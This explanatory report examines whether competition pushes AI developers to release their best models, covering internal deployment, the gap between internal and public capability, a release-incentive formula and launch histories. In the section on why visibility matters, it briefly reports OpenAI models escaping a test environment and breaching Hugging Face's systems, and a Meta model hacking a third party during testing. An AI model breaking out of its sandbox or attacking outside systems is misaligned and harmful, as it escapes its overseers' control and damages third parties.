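# Whether competition forces frontier AI capabilities into public view

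## Internal use, limited release and public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Only a few companies build such models, and they usually use a new one internally before they sell it. Some models never go on sale. The public therefore judges the state of AI mostly from products, which can lag behind what the companies already have. AI governance researchers disagree about whether competition keeps that lag short. Some argue that it pushes companies to release their best models, while others argue that a close race gives companies reasons to withhold them. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because companies, researchers and lawmakers use words such as "deployed" in different senses.

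As of December 2026, the strongest models on sale come from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta, the owner of Facebook, also develops frontier models. These companies compete closely. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that all four launched or updated leading models in the first week of September 2026. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the new model beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on most of the tests that list a score for both, but trailing it by 61.2 to 65.7 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

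### The life of one model

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient model to follow, because OpenAI published so much about it before anyone could buy it.

A model begins with the main training run, in which thousands of chips process a huge amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. Axios reported that Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas.

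Further training then turns the raw model into a useful one. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, the company's models learn this way to work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A growing share of the improvement in AI comes from this stage, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the field by scientists, which the German technology site Heise summarised in *AI Safety Report 2026*. The training has no definite end. For example, while OpenAI prepared Astra for sale, it was holding back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of the same model.

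Internal deployment starts when the company's own staff use the model for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. Testing starts earlier and continues during deployment, but real use can reveal problems that tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught, and that it paused access. OpenAI was more careful with Astra. It required the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and then restricted its use for a period before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

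OpenAI then announced Astra in stages. On August 1, 2026, it published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which an internal version of Astra had produced. The Decoder noted in *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* that this was the first official confirmation of the name. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety rules for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and disclosed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen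 safeguards. Astra had been in the news for a month by then, but ordinary customers had not yet used it.

On September 3, OpenAI began a limited release, which gives access only to selected outside organisations or vetted users. Companies also call this trusted access. Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that the purpose was to let businesses fix vulnerabilities first, and compared the release to Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos.

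Public release followed within days. A model is publicly released when any customer can use it, whether through an app, a paid interface for programmers, or weights they can download and run themselves. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Astra reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers a day after the launch, but only in the tools for longer jobs and for coding. Using it in the ordinary chat window required the Pro plan.

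The version on general sale still refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to those abilities. A model can therefore be in public release for most purposes but in limited release for one.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists three later models that also seem to have been used internally first, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and adds that a company can use a model internally without ever releasing it. Safe Superintelligence plans to offer only one product, a safe superintelligence, so it will probably not release the models it builds before then.

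### Two senses of "internal deployment"

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) says a company deploys a system internally when it makes the system available only to itself. By this definition, Astra stopped being an internal deployment when an outside organisation first logged in, even if OpenAI's engineers kept using it as before.

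*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that definition for roughly this reason. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does "privileged" work inside the company, meaning work that materially shapes its research, development or operations: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, maintaining core infrastructure. Whether customers can also use the model makes no difference, since an error in the next model's training data does the same damage either way. For models that only the developer can use, the paper prefers the term "unreleased models".

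In this report, "internal deployment" means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. This definition is closer to that of Charnock and colleagues, but slightly wider because it covers any real work, not only privileged work. A model that ordinary customers cannot use is "in limited release" if selected outsiders have access to it and "unreleased" if none do.

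A company's internal version of a model may behave differently from the released version, even if both have the same name. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the released version alone what the company can do with the model.

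### Access, disclosure and independent observation

When people say that a model is "out", or that a company is "open" about it, they may be referring to access, disclosure or independent observation. Access is the ability to use the model for one's own purposes. Disclosure is information the company publishes about the model. Independent observation means that someone outside the company's control examines the model and is free to report the findings to the public, or at least to a regulator.

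These usually arrive together on launch day, which makes them easy to confuse. Some invented cases pull them apart:

- A company rents its new model to forty banks. The contract forbids them to publish or pass on any test results, and the company itself publishes nothing. The banks have access, but there is no disclosure, and nobody is free to report an examination.
- A company publishes a hundred-page report on a model that only its own engineers can use. Readers get plenty of disclosure and no means of checking it.
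- A company lets an auditor test its unreleased model for three weeks in a locked room. The auditor reports to a government agency, and the company neither sells the model nor publishes a word. Here there is independent observation alone.

Astra's situation in August was close to the second case. Anyone could examine the ten mathematical solutions, some of them with proof-checking software, but the public could not examine the model. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. In a post on *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Without that number, readers cannot work out how often the model succeeds, whereas someone with access could have tried it on new problems. Charnock and colleagues concede that their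 own proposal for more disclosure has the same weakness, because a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check.

The third case also has real examples. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot in which METR and three other organisations examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Independent observation therefore does not strictly require a public release, although release brings far more observers.

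### The calendar gap and the capability gap

Two measures describe how far the public is behind. The calendar gap is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its public release. The capability gap is the difference in ability between a company's best internal model and its best publicly released model on a given date.

If solving open problems counts as real work, Astra's calendar gap was more than 34 days. OpenAI published the model's mathematics results on August 1 and released it more widely on September 4, but the model had solved the problems before the results were published.

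A calendar gap alone reveals little about ability. Suppose that a company's best model gains one point a month on some scale, steadily, and that every improvement reaches the public three months after the staff first use it. The public is then always three points behind, which is three months of improvement. Now let the pace double to two points a month and leave the delay alone. The calendar gap is still three months, but the capability gap is six points, as much as the company used to gain in half a year. To bring it back to three points the company would have to release after six weeks. As long as the pace is steady, the relation is just

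capability gap = pace of progress × delay.

AI R&D automation, the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produces better models, makes such a doubling plausible. If internal models speed up this work, a release schedule that looks unchanged from outside will hide a growing amount of progress.

Real models arrive in jumps, and this makes the capability gap hard to read off at any single moment. Take the original pace of one point a month, but let the progress come as one new model every six months, each six points better than the last, with the same three-month delay. For the first three months after a new model appears internally the gap is six points. Then the company releases it and the gap falls to zero until the next one is ready. The average is still three, yet someone who checks on a particular day will find either six or nothing. (Measurements of actual gaps have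 this problem and several others.)

If a company never releases a certain model but sells an equally good one four months later, the second model closes the capability gap that the first created, even though the first model's calendar gap never closes.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can use it to copy part of a released model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, and a company can do the same with its own models. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep their largest model to themselves, partly for fear that others would distil it, and to distil it into the cheaper models that they sell. Customers would then get some of the largest model's ability without access to the model itself.

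### Why it matters who can see

Users have a stake in whether capabilities are made public, partly because they want to get what they pay for and partly because they need warning. A model that can break into well-protected systems concerns everyone who runs such a system, including people who will never buy a subscription, and they can prepare only if they know the model exists. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney also warn that unreleased models may be the first with serious abilities in hacking or biological weapons design, and that an adversary could steal them before the public has heard of them. They give a milder example of a hidden model, an OpenAI system that had reached gold-medal level on the problems of a leading mathematics competition and that the company did not plan to release for months.

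If researchers outside the companies can test only older models, their findings about what AI can do or how it fails may be out of date by the time they publish. This problem gets worse as progress speeds up.

Governments also face the problem that a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Soon afterwards Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked a third party's system during outside testing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reposted on the site of US Representative Lieu's office. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as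 the models improve.

Kwon and Casper argue that governments cannot reliably find out which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or whether the company follows its own safety rules. They also observe that internal use is "upstream" of everything the public later sees, because internal models help to build future products. A government that waits for a product's release learns of decisions about internal use after the company has made them.

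## The argument that rivals force release, premise by premise

A company that could keep a strong model for its own use may still release it, because rivals will win its customers if it doesn't. Hadshar and Davidson rely on this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They write that competition gives developers a very strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would have no competitors to keep up with, so it would lack this incentive to sell its most advanced systems.

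Their main worry is power: people who cannot use the best AI will be weak compared with those who can. But the same reasoning bears on visibility, since outsiders can hardly examine a system that its developer neither sells nor shows to anyone. To conclude that competition brings frontier capabilities into public view, one has to accept four premises:

1. A company that withholds its best model loses customers, money or staff to rivals.
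2. This loss is greater than what the company gains by withholding.
3. The model it then releases is close to its best.
4. Release lets outsiders see what the model can do.

A companion claim is that a developer without rivals can keep its best model to itself. The first premise doesn't apply to such a developer, because it has no competitors to lose customers to.

### One project or several

Forethought compares one western project with several on racing, security and concentration of power, and reaches a firm view only on parts of this.

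A merger would probably reduce racing between western developers, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can still race each other. Regulation could also slow several companies down without merging them. A merger would lose some benefits of rivalry, too. Competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible, so the public could learn something even about unreleased models. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, but China might respond by centralising too.

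It is also hard to predict whether a single project would be more secure against theft. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would be a more attractive target.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Their best guess is that this would make centralising bad on balance, but they call the overall question very unclear and their note rough.

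Hadshar and Davidson also consider the reply that a government could order a single project to share, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. They answer that such an arrangement would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. The companion claim requires only that a lone developer's reasons to release are weaker and easier to remove than those of a developer with rivals, not that it will always withhold.

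The single project in their note would work closely with the US government, which might fund it. A dominant private company has to pay for its own chips, so it has a reason to sell even without rivals.

### When release pays

A simple rule shows how these incentives combine. A company releases a model if

R + L > K + D + S

where, over some period,

- R is the new revenue that the model brings in;
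- L is the revenue that the company keeps from going to rivals;
- K is the research value of the computing power that serving customers would use;
- D is the cost of rivals learning from the model, for instance by distillation;
- S is the cost of safeguards and of turning the model into a product.

L can also include the investment and staff that the company would otherwise lose. The table applies the rule to four cases, using invented figures in millions of dollars a month.

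| Case | R | L | K | D | S | For release | Against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | 100 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 300 | Release |
| No rivals | 100 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Withhold |
| No rivals, high prices | 250 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 50 | 250 | 200 | Release |
| Close rivals that learn fast | 100 | 300 | 150 | 250 | 50 | 400 | 450 | Withhold |

The company with close rivals gains 100 by releasing. If the rivals disappear, L and D both fall to zero, because nobody is left to take its customers or copy its model. Release then brings in 100 and costs 200, so the company withholds, which illustrates the companion claim.

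In the third case the company still has no rivals, but it uses its position to charge more. Release now earns 250 and costs 200, so a monopolist may release too. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, goes further and argues that one or two developers with a long lead would do best to sell their models at a high markup. That is close to the opposite of what Forethought expects, and the disagreement is partly about R. Forethought emphasises the pressure that a lone developer escapes, while Big Technology focuses on the prices it could charge. A monopolist could also sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the best one for itself, an option the table leaves out.

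The fourth case has the same rivals as the first, except that they are better at learning from what the company releases. This raises D from 100 to 250, so the company withholds even though it would still lose 300 in revenue by doing so.

Rivalry therefore enters both sides of the rule. Moving D across gives

R + (L − D) > K + S

and a monopolist faces the same condition without the bracket. If R, K and S stay the same, rivals make release more attractive only when L is greater than D. In the first case the bracket is worth 200, more than enough to cover the monopolist's shortfall of 100. In the fourth it is worth only 50.

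A scenario in Whitfill's post on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates how large D could be. In it, OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to train GPT-8, and then sells GPT-8. A rival could use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Stix and colleagues suggest that, for this kind of reason, a company that expects a winner-take-all market may not want to release a highly capable system until it has a "champion". K may also grow if AI research becomes the main use of the best models, which would be another reason to withhold them.

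The rule is crude because it compares gains and costs over a single month, while a customer who leaves may never come back and a research lead may compound. Outsiders don't know the real values, and the companies can only estimate some of them. The rule is still useful for working out which observations would count for or against each premise.

### Whether withholding costs more than it gains

Business customers seem ready to switch. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's and took market share from OpenAI's consumer business. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business revenue after its coding tool became popular, and OpenAI's own coding tool was quickly catching up. Several business leaders said their IT teams were avoiding long-term commitments to any one model. If customers can leave this easily, L could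 be large.

However, these customers were moving between products that were already on sale. Their moves show that a company loses customers when its products fall behind, which is slightly different from losing them because it withholds a model. A company whose second-best model is as good as anything its rivals sell might withhold its best one and lose almost no customers. Better evidence for the first premise would be a company that was known to have a stronger model in-house, lost customers to a rival while withholding it, and stopped losing them after releasing it. If a company withheld its best model for many months and kept growing as fast as before, that would count against the premise.

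The loss may also hurt some companies more than others. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. The most common reason participants gave for expecting public release was financial pressure, which came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive", since AI companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and investors want to see revenue grow. But some participants thought that a laboratory inside a larger technology company would be freer to withhold models than one that depends on selling access to them. By that reasoning, losing AI customers would hurt Google less than Anthropic.

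The same interviews give less support to the second premise, at least for models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on such models, 10 expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The most common argument for withholding, raised in 12 interviews, was that release would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. These are predictions from a small, non-random sample, and they are weak evidence about ordinary models. Researchers cited competition both as a reason for release and as a reason against it, as one would expect if L and D are both large.

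Big Technology adds a way to gain from withholding a model that is unrelated to research. A company with a narrow lead could use its best model to build software that competitors cannot match, and sell the software instead of the model. The essay considers this unlikely, partly because it would probably wreck revenue from model access just as the companies prepare to list on the stock market. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea and said of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

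A release is weak evidence for the second premise. It suggests that the company expected to gain, but R alone may have been enough, as with the monopolist who charges high prices. Isolating the effect of rivals would require seeing the same company release sooner when a competitor draws close and later when the competitor falls behind, while the company's safety problems and chip supply stay roughly the same. Such comparisons are hard to find in an industry with only a handful of companies.

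Information from inside the companies would help more. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the average share of their internal computing that goes to internally deployed models each month. They say a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use can show how fast a company is automating its research. If such a shift happened while paying customers were short of capacity, it would suggest that K had begun to outweigh L. Charnock and colleagues also warn that publishing such figures might lead rivals to speed up their own internal research, so they suggest giving the sensitive details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

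### Whether the released model is close to the best

Even if the first two premises are true, companies could still keep their best models to themselves. The rule above treats release as a yes-or-no decision, but a company can also release a weaker model.

In the earlier example, the company with close rivals gains 100 a month by releasing its best model. Suppose it could instead release a smaller model that is cheaper to run, gives less away to competitors and needs fewer safeguards. New revenue would fall a little, to 80, and the revenue kept from rivals would fall to 280, but K would drop to 70, D to 60 and S to 40. The smaller model would bring in 360 and cost 170, for a gain of 190, so competition would lead the company to release a model while withholding its best one.

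Now a rival launches something better than the smaller model. Customers start to leave, so the smaller model keeps only 150 from going to rivals instead of 280, and its gain falls to 60. If the best model would still keep 300, the company now gains more by releasing it.

In this example, the company has to match the models its rivals have released, and their unreleased models put no direct pressure on it. If every company holds back its newest model, each can compete with its second-best, and the public sees a lively market in models one step behind the newest. The pressure to release the best model is strongest on a company that has fallen behind, and the leader may be able to stay ahead without releasing its own.

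The claim that rivalry speeds release, which is mainly about the calendar gap, differs from the claim that rivalry forces companies to release their best model, which is mainly about the capability gap. A launch soon after a competitor's launch supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if the company had nothing much better in use internally.

Testing the stronger claim requires comparing internal and released models on the same scale and the same dates. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton does this with a chart from METR's report on Anthropic and finds that the gap averaged about 5 points on AECI, a capability index, from late February to late September 2026. Whether 5 points is "close" depends on the pace of progress.

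There are other signs that companies keep strong models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. If employees are right that a model is too dangerous to release, S is no longer an ordinary cost, because spending on safeguards may never be enough. In that case, losing customers cannot force a release. A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Neither article measures the gap between internal and public models. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic compete about as fiercely as any two AI companies, and there would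 be little need for Patel's rule if competition had already forced them to release their best models.

More regular disclosure would make this premise easier to check. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores on a few public tests of software engineering and AI research for each major internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They also want developers to explain how these models relate to the ones on sale and where the internal models are much stronger. Internal and released scores that stayed close over several generations of models would support the premise, while a persistent lead of many months would count against it.

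### Whether release makes the capability visible

The last premise is the easiest to take for granted. Once anyone can use a model, thousands of people try it on problems its developer never thought of. The best confirmation would be a list of important abilities and faults that the developer missed or left out of its own report and outsiders found after release.

But a company can release a model and still hide part of what it can do, as with Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Competition can cause some of this hiding. A reply to Whitfill points out that OpenAI does not reveal the full reasoning of its reasoning models, so that competitors cannot use it as training data. This lowers D and makes release more attractive, but it also withholds something outside researchers would like to study. The reply adds that a company could limit how much outsiders use its best model.

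Such a limit would matter because a model's ability depends partly on how much computing power it uses while working on a problem. Charnock and colleagues note that extra computing at this stage can raise a model's abilities far beyond what its training alone would suggest. A customer who spends $20 and a company that spends $2 million may therefore get very different results from the same model. One could test this by giving independent researchers the developer's budget and settings and seeing whether they find abilities that ordinary users had not.

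Outsiders sometimes learn what a model can do without a release. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cybersecurity skills, before releasing it. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected word of major advances to get out through leaks and a culture of boasting. So when the public knows what a model can do, competition to sell it may not be the reason. This is consistent with the fourth premise, which is only that releasing a model is enough to make its capabilities visible.

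## Launches brought forward by a rival

If companies lose customers, money or staff by withholding a model, we would expect them to sometimes hurry a launch in response to a rival. People inside OpenAI say it has done this more than once. A hurried launch is evidence that a company's leaders expected losses from waiting, but not necessarily that those losses would have occurred. Many launches that look like responses to a rival would have happened the same week anyway.

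### How to tell a response from a coincidence

To show that a rival brought a launch forward, an outsider would need to know what date the company had planned before the rival moved, and that it chose an earlier one because of the rival. Outsiders rarely know both. The best substitute is an internal memo or an executive's admission, since companies don't like to admit they rushed. Accounts from several insiders who remember the old plan are nearly as good. A single anonymous report of a changed date is weaker. A denial by itself is weak evidence, because a company would probably deny rushing whether or not it had.

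Two launches in the same week are weak evidence. Suppose that four companies each launch something every 30 days, on dates unrelated to one another. After one company's launch, the chance that a particular rival launches in the next seven days is 7/30, or 23%. The chance that at least one of the three rivals does so is

1 − (23/30)³ ≈ 55%.

If every company launches once a fortnight instead, the chance rises to 1 − (1/2)³, or about 88%. Even same-day launches are not very surprising, since with monthly launches a company should expect about one a year by luck (12 launches × 3 rivals × 1/30 = 1.2).

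Real companies may launch about that often. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, says in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that companies release variants every one or two weeks, "like patches to regular software". According to the same article, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A week is far too short to build such a model from scratch, so Opus 4.6 can at most have affected GLM-5's finishing touches and release date.

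Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex only minutes after Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and OODA Loop described the announcement as timed to coincide. A gap that short is unlikely to be chance. But both models were clearly finished by then, so either company could at most have changed the day or hour of its launch in response to the other.

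Companies also move dates for reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it planned to make the models generally available. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that it had delayed the public launch at the US government's request. OpenAI launched the models publicly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Anthropic had disabled its two most advanced models for all users after a government order of June 12. The two companies' release dates that summer are therefore better evidence of government intervention than of competition.

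### ChatGPT and the first Claude

Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. Reuters puts the first version a few months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and kept Claude in-house for safety testing.

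Rumours of a rival's project reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, but Altman now told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (republished by Inside Retail in June 2026). One recalled the sudden demand to "ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, three to four months before the date it had considered.

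This is strong evidence that a rival changed the timing, because the sources describe the old plan, the rumour and the order that followed. But the sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier, and a date that officials "considered" may never have been a firm plan. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also gives Altman a motive besides beating competitors, which was to observe how people used the tool.

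OpenAI launched ChatGPT so hastily that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Those who knew placed bets on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million in five days. Expectations were low partly because the product was weak. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI dealt with the flaws by warning about them. Altman's announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release". This does not prove that OpenAI skipped a particular safety test, but two weeks left little time for new ones.

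When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older, weaker model from the GPT-3.5 family, its staff were already using GPT-4 internally. The company had already been selling GPT-3.5 models to programmers, but ChatGPT was most people's first direct experience of what such models could do. The launch that the rumour about Claude brought forward therefore made AI much more visible, but it did not reveal OpenAI's frontier model.

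The episode also suggests that companies react to what their rivals might release, as well as to what they have released. Anthropic had released nothing, but a rumour that it might was enough to bring the launch forward.

Anthropic held Claude back until March 2023, when it launched, according to NDTV. Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost the company billions of dollars. In a 2026 interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive". This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the first premise, because a company withheld a product and a rival took the market. However, nobody knows how a company of 50 people would have coped with a million users in five days. Reuters also describes Anthropic as having caught up after about three years, so the loss was not permanent.

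Amodei compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. OpenAI does better by releasing whether Anthropic releases or waits. The comparison fits what happened in 2022, but Anthropic's restraint could not reassure OpenAI, which had heard about the chatbot but not about the decision to hold it back. Amodei told Perrigo that waiting was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

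### Launching on the eve of a rival's event

Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. It had held back its earlier chatbots, but on February 6, 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced one named Bard. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology.

ChatGPT clearly influenced Google's plans, and The Atlantic lists Bard among the releases it prompted. The evidence that Microsoft's event determined the exact day of Google's announcement is much weaker, since it rests mainly on the dates. Google also hurried only the announcement, since at first only trusted testers could use Bard. Public access began on March 21, through a waiting list in the United States and Britain.

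Google's haste hurt its parent company, Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard was found to contain a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google replied that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with the trusted testers. It had therefore advertised Bard before that stage of testing began.

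Google answered its rival with Bard, which ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, one of the company's language models. This version needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Google had described a much larger model, PaLM, the previous April. At the end of March, Pichai, Google's chief executive, acknowledged on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that the company clearly had more capable models than the one in Bard.

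In 2024, OpenAI did to Google roughly what Google had done to Microsoft, presenting GPT-4o on May 13, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date in March, so OpenAI had two months to plan around it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before the conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had moved the launch forward to beat Google. That is one side's accusation in a court case, but together with the Journal's reporting it suggests that the timing was deliberate.

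The most detailed account of what a company cut comes from The Washington Post, which reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. One employee told the newspaper that the company had basically failed at the process. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company hadn't cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true if the staff worked extreme hours to complete every required test, but testing this way leaves less time to investigate a strange result.

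GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than its predecessor, and OpenAI offered it to free users, but OpenAI said it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. The striking new ability was natural spoken conversation, which OpenAI demonstrated in May but began releasing only at the end of July, to a small group of subscribers. The rush to present first therefore brought forward the demonstration of the voice feature, while customers waited months to use it.

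### An admission and a memo

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a far lower price. A week later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, that having a new competitor was invigorating, and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Few executives have said so plainly that a rival was changing their schedule, but it is hard to identify the releases that OpenAI moved. The company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, but it had said in December that it would do so around the end of January. The full o3, which OpenAI had shown in December with much better results, did not go on general sale until April 16. A version of it reached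 some customers on February 2 inside a research tool, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month. R1 may have brought that tool forward, but Altman's remark doesn't establish that it did.

R1 more likely affected who could use OpenAI's models. Three days after DeepSeek released R1, which was free to use, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, their first access to an OpenAI reasoning model. If this was a response to R1, pressure from DeepSeek brought a weaker model to more people while OpenAI's best model remained largely unavailable.

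Google put OpenAI under similar pressure that November with Gemini 3. OpenAI's internal reaction reached the press within two weeks. Fortune (2025), citing the technology site The Information, described a December 1 memo in which Altman declared a "code red" to put more resources into ChatGPT. The memo is strong evidence that competition changed the company's priorities, but it is less clear that competition changed a launch date. The phrase is also less dramatic than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses such declarations to make staff focus on one topic.

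OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Tom Warren of The Verge had reported, according to TechYes, that the company first planned to launch it later in December but moved the date up to December 9 because of competitors. 9to5Mac pointed to the shrinking interval between models. GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red was why GPT-5.2 came out that week. She said the code red helped with the release but that the model had been in development for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives added that selected customers had tested it for several weeks, which means a working version existed before the memo.

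These accounts don't really conflict. A company can't build a model in ten days, but it can release a nearly finished one on the 11th instead of the 20th. Warren's sources also placed the original date in December, so OpenAI brought the launch forward by less than three weeks, compared with three or four months for ChatGPT.

In the memo, OpenAI postponed its advertising plans and other projects. Simo insisted that safety was a top priority and that the company released models only when it was confident it had followed its safety protocols. No test schedule has become public that would let outsiders check this, as one did for GPT-4o.

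GPT-5.2 improved on the models OpenAI had been selling. On GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows OpenAI's and Google's models tied at 62 on an independent coding index. GPT-5.2 may not have been OpenAI's best model, since the company had announced an unreleased gold-medal mathematics model in July.

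### The crowded autumn of 2026

The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) treats the four companies' launches in the first week of September 2026 as a sign of how hard they are competing. The week looks like a good example of rivals forcing each other to launch. Semafor noted that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models.

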